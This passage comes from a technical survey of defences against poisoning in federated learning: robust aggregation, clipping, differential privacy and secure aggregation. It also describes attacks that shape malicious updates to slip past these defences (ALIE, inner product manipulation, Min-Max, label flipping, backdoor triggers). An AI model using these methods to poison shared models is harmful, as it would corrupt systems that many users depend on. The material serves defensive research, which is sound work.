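| Plain average | 99 | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Krum | 90 | 93 | 37 | 53 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80 | 96 | 64 | 79 |
| Geometric median | 83 | 97 | 79 | 91 |
| Centred clipping | 99 | 99 | 92 | 93 |

Under the mimic attack, every robust rule did worse than plain averaging. Centred clipping did only slightly worse, probably because it shortens long updates instead of discarding them.

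Sorting images by digit is an extreme way to make clients differ, and it doesn't involve groups of people. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports work by Touat and colleagues, who found that standard robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, and that this particularly affects minority groups.

Trying to help badly served users can make them look more suspicious. In *q*-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power *q*, so that the people the model serves worst have more influence. With *q* = 1, the multiplier for a client with a loss of 2 is four times that for a client with a loss of 0.5. *FUSE* (2026) points out that a server can't distinguish this honest enlargement from an attacker's by length alone. Norm clipping would therefore undo some of the correction.

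Some exclusion happens before the server applies any robust rule. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that when a server stops waiting for slow devices, its model better represents the owners of fast ones. It also warns that schemes for rewarding useful contributions risk punishing honest clients who don't conform.

Among institutions, whether a client counts as unusual can depend on its size. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of small groups of hospitals, explains that if a robust rule weights clients by how much data they have, its ability to withstand attackers depends on their share of the data rather than their number. If one hospital has 55% of the records and nine others have 5% each, a weighted median always returns the large hospital's value. The study also distinguishes the damage a large hospital does if it turns hostile from the loss of its honest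 data, which even perfect detection could not restore.

Rejecting outliers also misses attackers whose updates look ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair while keeping its accuracy within a small margin of normal. The malicious updates stay within the usual spread of honest ones, so distance-based rules don't reject them. A server could therefore discard a dialect speaker's update and accept an attacker's update meant to make the model work worse for dialect speakers.

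### Mixing updates in buckets

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. With groups of *s*, the variance among honest averages falls by a factor of *s*. But one hostile update contaminates its whole group's average, so the share of contaminated averages can be up to *s* times the share of hostile updates.

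Bucketing pairs the ten clients at random and takes the median of the pairs' averages. Two-thirds of the time, the three 1s land in different pairs, so three pairs average 0.5, two average 0, and the median is 0.5. Otherwise, two of the 1s share a pair and the median is 0. Over many rounds the result averages 0.33, close to the correct value of 0.3 if every client is honest. Without bucketing, the median would always be 0.

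If the three clients are hostile, the right answer is 0, but the server's result still averages 0.33. If they sent −19 instead of 1, the median would be −9.5 two-thirds of the time. Bucketing in pairs with the median requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be hostile, and here 30% are.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that combining bucketing with momentum reduces the squared gradient to order *δζ*² for rules such as the geometric median. That matches the floor up to a constant but doesn't get below it. Still, the geometric median's rise in accuracy from 79% to 91% under the mimic attack suggests that bucketing can help a lot in practice.

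### Models large enough to fit every client

In the example, the dialect speakers and the majority conflict because one weight can't be both 0 and 1. A larger model might learn to recognise the dialect from the surrounding words and make the right prediction for each group. Once the model fits every honest client's data, their gradients are all zero, so any attacker still trying to change the weights stands out.

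Karimireddy and colleagues express this by assuming that the variance of honest gradients is at most *B*²‖∇𝓛<sub>H</sub>‖², with no fixed *ζ*² added. The floor then disappears, and training can reach a gradient of zero despite the attackers. Their proof requires *B*² to be below 1/(60*cδ*), where *c* depends on the rule. For the geometric median with bucketing, the smallest *c* they prove is 16, so with 10% of clients hostile, *B*² must be below about 0.01. They point out that allowing a larger *ζ*² always makes a smaller *B*² possible, but that brings the floor back. In their experiments on digits, *B*² fell as they made the network wider.

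If two users want different endings to exactly the same sentence, no shared model, however large, can satisfy both unless its input identifies who is typing.

### A small trusted dataset

The two cases look identical only if the server has no other evidence, and in FLTrust it also has a small clean dataset. In each round, the server computes its own update from this data and scores each client by the cosine between the client's update and its own. It discards updates with negative scores, rescales the rest to the length of its own update, and averages them, weighted by score.

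This works if the trusted data represent the people the model is for, because whoever chooses that data in effect decides which users are treated as normal. Suppose the server's data contain no dialect and its update is (1, 0), while a dialect speaker sends (0.2, 1). The cosine is about 0.2, so the dialect speaker's update gets about a fifth of the weight of an update that points in exactly the same direction as the server's.

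*FUSE* uses trusted labelled examples to estimate each client's loss, so it can recognise an honest update that *q*-fair weighting has enlarged. In its experiments, accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative. It still rejected up to 9.7% of the honest updates from high-loss clients, which the weighting is meant to protect. Ruan and colleagues leave trusted-data methods out of their analysis because the server often has no trusted data.

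### Separate models for separate groups

Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier defences that cluster clients while guarding against outliers. If the server trains one model for each cluster, the seven clients get a model with a weight of 0 and the three get one with a weight of 1. The server no longer has to decide whether the three are honest, because if they are hostile, they spoil only their own model.

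Clustering assumes that real differences between users form clear groups, and that each group has an honest majority. Small groups are easier to take over. If 30 of 1,000 clients write in a dialect, 31 attackers who imitate them would outnumber them in the dialect cluster while making up only about 3% of all clients.

Ditto gives each client a model of its own. The clients train a shared model *w* in the usual way, and each also trains a personal model *v* by minimising its own loss plus a penalty of (*λ*/2)‖*v* − *w*‖² for straying from the shared one. For a client that prefers the value *a*, the result in the one-weight example is

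$$v = \frac{a + \lambda w}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the server returns 0 and *λ* is 0.25, a dialect speaker's personal weight is 0.8, much closer to 1. If an attack moves the shared weight to −1, the majority clients' personal weights are −0.2. A smaller *λ* protects a client more from both the attackers and the majority, but the client also learns less from everyone else. At *λ* = 0, each client trains alone. Ditto therefore suits people with plenty of data, while a new user with none has to rely on the shared model.

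### A shared representation with personal heads

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, split the model instead. Most of the network turns an input into a list of useful features, called a representation, and a final linear layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. Each client fits its own head, then sends the server an update for the representation only. The server combines the clients' updates using a robust rule. Giving each user of a language model their own small set of weights applies the same idea.

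Their convergence bound has no heterogeneity floor, and its remaining terms shrink with more rounds or more data per client. The main assumption is that a single representation, with a suitable head for each client, can fit every honest client's data. As training approaches that representation, honest clients' updates to it become more similar, even if their heads are completely different. The proof also requires that training start close enough to the right representation, that each client have a minimum amount of data and find the best head for that data in every round, and that *κ* be small.

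The main assumption could fail in practice for dialect speakers. If their dialect needs features that nobody else uses, only their updates will add those features to the representation, and a robust rule may discard those updates. The two-case argument then applies to the shared part of the model.

Toso and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 50 honest and 5 hostile clients in each round, giving each client images from only two of the ten classes. Under the mimic attack, personal heads raised accuracy from 46% to 89% when the server used Krum with nearest neighbour mixing. On handwritten characters divided by writer, accuracy rose from 70% to 92%. Much of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from an easier task rather than from resistance to attackers, because each personal head only has to distinguish two classes, while the shared model has to choose among ten.

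Their third test avoids that problem because the task at every school is to predict the same kind of number, an exam score. In that test, which covered 139 schools, personal heads reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%, depending on the attack and the aggregation rule.

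## Limiting each user's influence: clipping, differential privacy and encrypted sums

Robust rules can hurt honest minorities because they discard updates that look unusual. A server can instead limit every client's influence equally, so it doesn't have to guess which clients are hostile. The damage hostile clients can do still depends on how many of them there are.

### Norm clipping

With a limit of *C*, the server replaces each update *v* with

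$$\mathrm{clip}(v, C) = v \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

If the maximum length *C* is 1, an update of length 0.6 is unchanged, and an update of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its length but keeps its direction. Centred clipping applies the same formula to the difference between each update and the previous round's result.

With a limit of 1, the −1,999 from the earlier round of 1,000 clients becomes −1, and the average is 0.998.

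Attackers can gain more influence by pushing in the same direction over many rounds. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 clients in each round are hostile. Each can add at most 1/1,000 to the average, so together they can add at most 0.01 per round. Over 500 rounds they can add up to 5, as much as all 1,000 clients could add in five rounds of pushing together at full length.

The effect of that 5 depends on whether the honest clients' gradients counteract it. They will if the attack makes the model worse at ordinary sentences, and 990 honest clients can easily outweigh ten attackers. But honest gradients may do little to counteract a backdoor like the one for purple cars. Clipping might therefore protect overall accuracy better than it prevents backdoors, but simulations are needed to test this.

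In a phone system, the same ten phones would rarely return each round, but if 1% of all phones are hostile, each round will still contain about ten hostile ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic for data poisoning, which reduces the total over 500 rounds to 0.5, and 0.01% realistic for model poisoning, which reduces it to 0.05.

Lowering the limit may not reduce an attacker's relative influence. If every update has a length of at least 1, clipping to 0.1 and then multiplying the average by ten gives the same result as clipping to 1. At best, clipping gives an attacker no more influence than anyone else. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of setting the limit, including using the median length of the round's updates and clipping each layer of the network separately.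 None was best on all three of their datasets.

### User-level differential privacy

Clipping limits how far one user can move the average. If the server also adds random noise of about that size, it becomes hard to tell whether the user took part at all. User-level differential privacy makes this precise. A randomised training procedure *M* has user-level (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for any two groups of users *D* and *D′* that differ by one user, and any set *E* of possible models,

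$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta .$$

*E* could be the set of models that complete "my password is" with a particular user's password. With *ε* = 0.1, that user's data can raise the probability of getting such a model by a factor of at most 1.11, plus a small allowance *δ*.

To provide the guarantee, the server clips each update *u<sub>i</sub>* to a length *S*, adds up the updates, adds Gaussian noise to every weight and divides by the number of clients *m*:

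$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}(u_i, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2 I)\right).$$

With 1,000 clients, *S* = 1 and *σ* = 1, one user moves the average by at most 0.001, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in every direction. Someone who saw the model before and after the round couldn't reliably tell whether that user had contributed. Each further round reveals a little more information about users, so the server must track the total *ε* over all of training.

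Although the noise in each weight is small, its total length across a million weights is about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, the greatest length the clipped average can have. The model still learns, because noise from different rounds partly cancels out while the honest clients' updates accumulate, but it is usually less accurate. Having more clients in each round reduces the noise. With 100,000, its length falls to 0.01.

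### What privacy implies about poisoning

A limit on any user's influence is also a limit on an attacker's. Suppose training without attackers produces a model with a certain backdoor with probability *p*. Adding one attacker raises this to at most *e<sup>ε</sup>p* (leaving *δ* aside for now), adding a second multiplies the limit by *e<sup>ε</sup>* again, and so on. With *k* attackers, and with *δ* included,

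$$\Pr[\text{outcome with } k \text{ attackers}] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome without them}] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

Unlike the theorems on robust aggregation, this bound covers backdoors, because it applies to any outcome, and it doesn't assume that honest clients resemble one another.

Its weakness is that it grows exponentially. The figures in the table are for *ε* = 1, leaving out *δ*, with an assumed 1-in-1,000 chance that a training run would produce the unwanted behaviour by accident.

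| Attackers | Largest possible factor | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 100% |

With ten attackers, the bound guarantees almost nothing. It limits only outcomes that would otherwise happen less than once in 22,000 runs, and even for those, a *δ* of one in a million grows to an allowance of about 1.3%.

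A server could keep the factor for ten attackers down to 2.7 by setting *ε* to 0.1. But if 0.01% of 10 million phones are hostile, there are 1,000 attackers, and *ε* would have to be 0.001 to keep the factor at 2.7. That takes very roughly a thousand times as much noise as *ε* = 1.

Real attacks may have far less effect than the bound allows. Ten clipped attackers among 1,000 clients move the average by only 0.01 per round, whatever *ε* is.

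The server must also do the clipping itself, because attackers could skip it. Some systems protect each training example instead of each user, and have the clients clip and add noise as they train. Xie and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee assumes attackers run the training program as written, so it covers data poisoning but not crafted updates. The guarantee is also much weaker against a single user who poisons many examples, because 600 poisoned examples count as 600 attackers in the formula.

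### Certified predictions

Xie and colleagues used the group bound to certify individual predictions. Suppose that, averaged over many training runs without attackers, the model gives its top answer a confidence of *F<sub>A</sub>* and the runner-up *F<sub>B</sub>*. Then *k* attackers can divide *F<sub>A</sub>* by at most *e<sup>kε</sup>* and multiply *F<sub>B</sub>* by at most the same factor. Ignoring *δ*, the top answer therefore stays on top as long as

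$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

With *ε* = 0.63 and confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, the right side is about 3.6, so three attackers cannot change the answer. The certificate holds against any attack by up to three attackers, including attacks not yet invented.

Reducing *ε* raises the limit in the formula, but it also adds noise, which makes the model less confident and lowers the limit. In an experiment with 200 users and a model that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the best *ε* was about 0.63. The model was 97% accurate without attackers, and the certificates covered at most about four attackers, or 2% of the users. For a harder task, telling aeroplanes from birds, the best *ε* was about 0.15. Certificates also covered fewer attackers when users' data differed more.

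These certificates apply to a prediction averaged over many models, and the researchers trained 1,000 models to estimate that average. Every training run uses the same people's data, so by the simplest accounting, 1,000 runs at *ε* = 0.63 add up to *ε* = 630, which is practically no privacy guarantee. A company that trains only one model keeps the guarantee of *ε* = 0.63, but it can't estimate the average well enough to be confident in the certificate.

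An earlier method, *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), needs only one training run. After each round, the server clips the weights of the whole model and adds noise to them. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 copies of the model with different random noise and uses their most common answer for each input. If the poisoned model is close enough to the one clean training would have produced, the noisy copies of the two models overlap so much that the most common answer is the same for both.

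The certificate gives a radius for each input. The prediction is safe if the trigger changed the attackers' training examples by less than that radius. But the radius halves if either the number of attackers or the factor by which they enlarge their updates doubles, and whoever runs the server knows neither number.

The proof also assumes that all the attackers act in the same round and train honestly afterwards, so the attack's effect fades over later rounds. It requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues tested CRFL only on logistic regression, a one-layer classifier. *CRFL* is therefore far from certifying a language model. When *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested the method against backdoor attacks, adding more noise strengthened the certificates but clearly lowered accuracy.

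### The cost of having both

A server might want to combine robust aggregation with user-level privacy. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a limit on how well any method can do this. With *f* hostile clients among *n*, a model of *d* weights, and heterogeneity *G*², the squared gradient left after training is, in the worst case, at least of order

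$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 \;+\; \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,(n-f)^2}.$$

The left-hand term is the heterogeneity floor from the previous section, and the right-hand term is the error added by privacy. Attackers increase the privacy error by a factor of at most 1.5, since *f* is less than half of *n*. In the worst case, then, the two errors roughly add up, and neither makes the other much larger.

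The number of clients mainly determines which term matters more. For a model with a million weights, *ε* = 0.5, *δ* = 10<sup>−8</sup> and 1% of clients hostile, the privacy term is thousands of times larger than the heterogeneity term with 1,000 clients, but less than a hundredth as large with a million. These ratios are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but they suggest that strong user-level privacy would harm a model trained by a group of hospitals far more than one trained by a phone company.

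The amount of noise needed also depends on the robust rule, because the noise has to hide the largest change one honest user could make to the result. Suppose 500 clients send −1, 500 send +1, and one more client could send either. That client's choice changes the median by 2 but the average by only 2/1,001, so the median may need about 1,000 times as much noise. The trimmed mean behaves more like the average, because one honest user's effect on it shrinks as the number of clients grows.

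Xiang and colleagues built a method around the trimmed mean, with clipping, noise and two kinds of momentum. Its error is close to the theoretical minimum for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point, but a gap remains for neural networks. They tested it on small image datasets with 1,000 clients, 250 of them hostile. With privacy noise, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached meaningful accuracy within their framework, and the trimmed mean was consistently better.

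### Adding up updates without seeing them

In all of these methods, the server sees every user's update, so users have to trust it. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so users need to trust it much less.

A common approach hides each update with random masks that cancel when the updates are added together. Suppose three clients, A, B and C, have updates of 0.8, 1.1 and −19. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 70.

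| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +50, +20 | 70.8 |
| B | 1.1 | −50, +70 | 21.1 |
| C | −19 | −20, −70 | −109 |
| Sum | −17.1 | 0 | −17.1 |

The server obtains the sum, −17.1, but none of the three updates. Real protocols choose the masks from a huge fixed range and let totals wrap around, like hours on a clock, so that nobody can infer anything about an update from its masked number.

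If B's phone loses its connection, the masks it shared with A and C no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the clients split their secrets into pieces and give the pieces to one another. If enough of the remaining clients combine their pieces, the server can remove the leftover masks.

Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to stop. The server in the example can see that the average, −5.7, looks wrong, but it can't tell that C is responsible. It can't run Krum, which requires the distance between every pair of updates, or take the median, which requires the individual values. It also can't clip the updates, because it doesn't know how long each one is. It can ask clients to clip their own, but the attackers will ignore the request.

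Differential privacy can then still protect honest users who clip their own updates, if the server adds noise to the sum before releasing the model. But its *e<sup>kε</sup>* limit on attackers no longer holds, because they can send updates of any length.

### Proofs that an update is within the limit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *RoFL* (2021), each client encrypts its update and attaches a proof that the hidden update is within the server's limit. The server leaves out any update whose proof fails.

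*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) builds such a proof on the fact that a whole number is the sum of four squares if and only if it is not negative. Suppose the limit is 4 and a client's update, rounded to whole numbers, is (2, 3). Its squared length is 13, which is 3 below the squared limit of 16, and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² + 0². The client proves that it knows four such numbers without revealing them or the update. An update of (3, 3) has a squared length of 18, so the difference is −2 and no four numbers will work.

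The proofs take a lot of computation. According to the overview *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the type of proof that RoFL uses stays short as updates get longer, but the time to create and check it grows in proportion to the number of weights. In RoFL, limiting the total length takes significantly more computation than limiting each weight separately, because the client also has to commit to the square of every weight. The opposite is true in Armadillo, where the proof of total length adds four numbers to the whole update, while the proof for separate weights adds three numbers per weight.

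A hostile client can also sabotage the protocol, for example by sending masks that don't cancel. Some systems can only detect this and abandon the round, which lets one client block training. The table shows how the overhead grows, as Ma and colleagues report it, where *n* is the number of clients, *ℓ* is the number of values in an update, and *C* is the size of a small committee of clients that helps decrypt the sum.

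| System | Client's computation grows with | Communication rounds per sum | Can finish despite sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | *ℓn*² | 4 | Yes |
| RoFL | *ℓ* log *n* | 6 | No |
| ACORN-robust | *ℓ* log *n* + log² *n* | 6 + log *n* | Yes |
| Armadillo | *ℓ* + *C* | 3 | Yes |

Each extra round adds delay because the server has to wait for slow phones. ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 rounds to add up the updates of 1,000 clients. Armadillo requires about 1.6 times as much computation on each client, but Ma and colleagues report that it computes the sum up to 8.9 times faster. They assume that at most 5% of clients are hostile, that at most 5% drop out, and that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can from the messages.

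These proofs make clipping possible again, and the *e<sup>kε</sup>* bound holds again if the server adds noise to the sum. They don't restrict the direction of an update, so the slow attack over 500 rounds still works. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions a more ambitious kind of proof, in which the client shows that it carried out a training step correctly. That would rule out many crafted updates, but the attacker could still poison the data, because a client that trains correctly on mislabelled photographs would pass.

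### Trusted hardware and filtering under encryption

Some processors have a sealed area that runs a fixed program and keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. If clients send their encrypted updates there, the program can decrypt them, run Krum or a trimmed mean, and release only the result. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites SEAR, a system that uses such hardware.

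Any aggregation rule can run this way without being redesigned. But users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Memory could also be a problem. Summing million-weight updates requires storing only a running total of about 4 megabytes, while Krum has to compare all the updates, and 1,000 of them take up about 4 gigabytes.

Another option is to filter the updates while they remain encrypted. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. In multiparty computation, several parties calculate the answer together, each holding a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own. Researchers have built versions of Multi-Krum, FLTrust and cosine filters using these techniques.

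Lesaignoux and colleagues explain why this takes so much computation. Ordinary software compares two numbers almost instantly and then skips any work it doesn't need. An encrypted calculation has to do the same work whatever the numbers are, because a shortcut would reveal something about them. Sorting values to find a median takes many comparisons for every weight in the model. Krum avoids sorting each weight, but with 1,000 clients and a million weights, computing the distances between updates takes about 500 billion multiplications per round. Xiang and colleagues describe the overhead of combining such cryptography with robust aggregation as prohibitive.

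Splitting the work among several servers can make it more efficient, but then users must trust the operators not to share what they hold. Ma and colleagues argue that companies rarely have a realistic way to arrange this. A company that runs all the servers itself has to keep them isolated from one another, and using outside servers adds engineering work and operational risk.

Lesaignoux and colleagues let the server see the updates and focused on stopping it from cheating. Their server discards updates whose direction differs too much from the rest, then publishes a proof that it applied the filter and calculated the average correctly. Even for this simpler task, they replaced methods such as the median with a filter that was easier to prove correct. Creating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they tested, and the average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4%. At five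 minutes per round, the proofs alone would take about three and a half days over 1,000 rounds.

### Showing the server a little more, or checking the finished model

Zhu and colleagues suggest combining their robust methods, some of which average updates in random buckets, with secure aggregation. One way would be to add up each bucket securely and run a robust rule on the bucket averages. The server would then see those averages but no single update.

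Larger buckets give clients more privacy, because each update is averaged with more others, but they also let the same number of attackers contaminate a larger share of the averages. With 1,000 clients in buckets of 10, ten attackers can contaminate at most 10 of the 100 averages, which a median can withstand. In buckets of 50, they could contaminate 10 of the 20 averages, and no aggregation rule can guarantee a reliable result when attackers control half of its inputs.

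Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, leave the encrypted updates alone and check the finished model while people use it. They use a small clean dataset to find neurons that are normally almost inactive, then reject any input that activates them much more than usual. They report detecting 100% of the images with a trigger, against a backdoor that otherwise worked 99% of the time. The method's usefulness also depends on how many harmless images it rejects. An attacker who knows about the check might train the backdoor to use neurons that are already active, or choose a backdoor that needs no added pattern, like the purple cars.

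## Simulated attacks that degrade the whole model, and how realistic they are

From 2019, researchers designed untargeted attacks that are much harder to filter out than a −19, because the malicious updates look like honest ones. However, their simulations usually made at least a fifth of the clients hostile, and it is disputed whether a real attacker could control that many.

### Small shifts inside the honest spread

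"A Little Is Enough", or ALIE (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), exploits the natural differences between honest updates. A value slightly below the average looks ordinary, and if all the attackers send the same one, it can become the median.

Suppose 9 of 25 clients are hostile. The median is the 13th value in order, so the nine attackers need four of the 16 honest clients to send something lower than they do. If the honest values follow a bell curve, a quarter of them lie more than 0.67 standard deviations below the average. The attackers therefore send the honest average minus 0.67 standard deviations, and the median lands on their value. They do this for every weight at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, give the general formula. With *f* attackers among *n* clients, the shift is the largest *z* for which

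$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f},$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *z* standard deviations above its average. In the example, the right side is 12/16, or 0.75.

The plain average resists this attack better than the median does. Nine attackers out of 25 move the average by only 0.24 standard deviations, about a third as far as they move the median.

Inner product manipulation, an attack from 2020, exploits the fact that the theorems limit the size of a rule's error but not its direction. Late in training, the honest values for a weight might average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. A result of −0.1 is only 0.2 from the correct answer, but it moves the weight in the wrong direction. Attackers try to produce such a result by sending a negative multiple of the honest average.

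### Attacks tailored to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues described an attack in 2020 that mainly assumes the attackers know which rule the server uses. The attackers estimate whether each weight would rise or fall without them, then push it the other way by the largest amount they can get past the rule. Against Krum, they test a crafted update by running Krum themselves, adjusting the update's size until Krum selects it. If no size works, they add more crafted updates close to the first, so that each has near neighbours. If they don't know the rule, they guess one.

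The earlier seven-client example shows why a less extreme false update can work better. The honest clients sent 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and when both attackers sent −19, Krum chose 0.95. If both attackers send 0.7 instead, the honest client at 0.8 gains two close neighbours and its score falls to 0.0425. The client at 0.95 still scores 0.0475, so Krum now chooses 0.8. The attackers have moved the result further from the honest average of 1.03, even though Krum selected neither of their updates.

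### Staying within honest distances

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack (2021) doesn't require knowing the server's aggregation rule. The attackers start from the average of the honest updates and move as far as they can in a harmful direction, while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum, from the same paper, instead limits the sum of squared distances to the honest updates.

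In a large model, these limits still let attackers move far from the honest average. Suppose each honest update lies a distance *R* from that average, in its own random direction. With many weights, two such directions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras two honest updates are about √2 × *R* apart. A malicious update at a distance *γ* from the average is about √(*R*² + *γ*²) from every honest update. Min-Max therefore allows *γ* to reach about *R*. Each malicious update is then no further from the average than an honest one, but the malicious updates all deviate in the same direction, while the honest deviations largely cancel out.

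Krum does especially badly here. With 9 attackers among 25 clients, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 14 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. An attacker's nearest neighbours are the other eight attackers' identical updates, at distance zero, and six honest updates at a squared distance of 2*R*² each, for a score of 12*R*². An honest client scores about 28*R*², so Krum picks the attackers' update.

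When honest clients' data differ more, *R* grows and the attackers can move further. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. On handwritten digits, accuracy under Min-Sum averaged about 89% across the defences when clients had similar data, but only about 25% when their data differed. Without an attack, accuracy was above 90% in both cases.

### Label flipping

Label flipping requires control of only the client's data, whereas the attacks above require control of its software. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, for example, the attacker relabels every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on.

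Shejwalkar and colleagues strengthened this attack. In one version, they gave each example the label to which a stand-in model assigns the lowest probability. They also matched the amount of poisoned data to the rule used to combine updates. Plain averaging is most vulnerable to a large amount, because more mislabelled examples produce a longer update. In their tests on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the average client had about 24 examples. Multi-Krum, however, rejected most poisoned updates computed from slightly more examples than that, but accepted most of those computed from about 10.

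Simulated attackers who could craft updates trained the model to increase its error on honest data, then searched for the length at which the resulting update did the most damage under the server's rule for combining updates.

### Results with a third of the clients hostile

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) tested several of these attacks with 9 hostile clients out of 25, all with similar data. The table gives final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10.

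| Rule | ALIE | Inner product manipulation | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 52.3 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 23.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.8 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 48.0 | 17.7 | 10.0 |
| Bulyan | 23.7 | 43.8 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| DnC | 57.3 | 51.3 | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Plain averaging did better than the median under ALIE, as expected from the arithmetic above. But it failed completely under inner product manipulation, in which the attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −10. If the honest average is *g*, the combined result is (16*g* − 90*g*)/25, or about −3*g*.

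Bulyan's guarantee requires 39 clients to handle nine attackers, so its results are less surprising than they look. Krum and the median were within the limits of their guarantees, which allow a large error when honest updates vary a lot.

DnC, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside Min-Max, was the only one of these rules to withstand all four attacks. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest along it. This works well against attackers who all deviate in the same direction, but the server has to specify the expected number of attackers.

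### What a quarter of the phones would cost

An attacker could plausibly compromise nine of 25 clients in a badly run consortium of institutions, but the same share of a phone network would be an enormous number of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of Google's keyboard, Gboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones.

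They put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so 250 million would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to break into the operating system on each one. The attacker could instead rent a network of infected phones or compromise a popular app. Either way, the attacker must avoid malware scanners and checks for tampered devices, and may need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the keyboard app changes. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share more easily, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

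At the 0.01% that they consider realistic for crafted updates, the attacker would need 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the same price. A government could afford that, but it is expensive for a criminal, who has no obvious way to profit from making the keyboard worse.

Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which gave them inside knowledge of such systems and also an interest in the answer.

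### Accuracy at realistic shares

They then simulated attacks with these smaller shares. They split FEMNIST, which has 62 classes of characters, among 34,000 clients and selected 50 in each of 500 rounds. They also used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, with 5,000. The table gives the percent accuracy that the paper's introduction reports under plain averaging.

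| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% send crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST. Data poisoning lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points and crafted updates by about 2, from a baseline of 82.3%. The two sets of figures differ on which attack was worse, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The CIFAR-10 figure for crafted updates is also hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

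Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems reasonable for data poisoning but too generous for crafted updates, because the ten-point loss in the table is larger than the three to seven points they describe elsewhere as significant for a company.

The paper also makes averaging look safer than it is, because it reports the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attackers multiply an update by as much as 10<sup>20</sup>, which ruins the model the first time the server selects one of them. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients hostile, the server selects a hostile client in about one round in 200, which can leave the model plenty of time to train first. But production systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round. A hostile client would then appear in about 39% of rounds, and the model would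 probably be ruined within the first few. The paper notes that selecting more clients per round makes this attack stronger.

Even at these small shares, then, a server that might receive crafted updates needs some protection.

### Two cheap defences

Norm clipping provides much of that protection. At realistic shares of hostile clients, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even when 1% of clients were hostile, which is ten to a hundred times the realistic share, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

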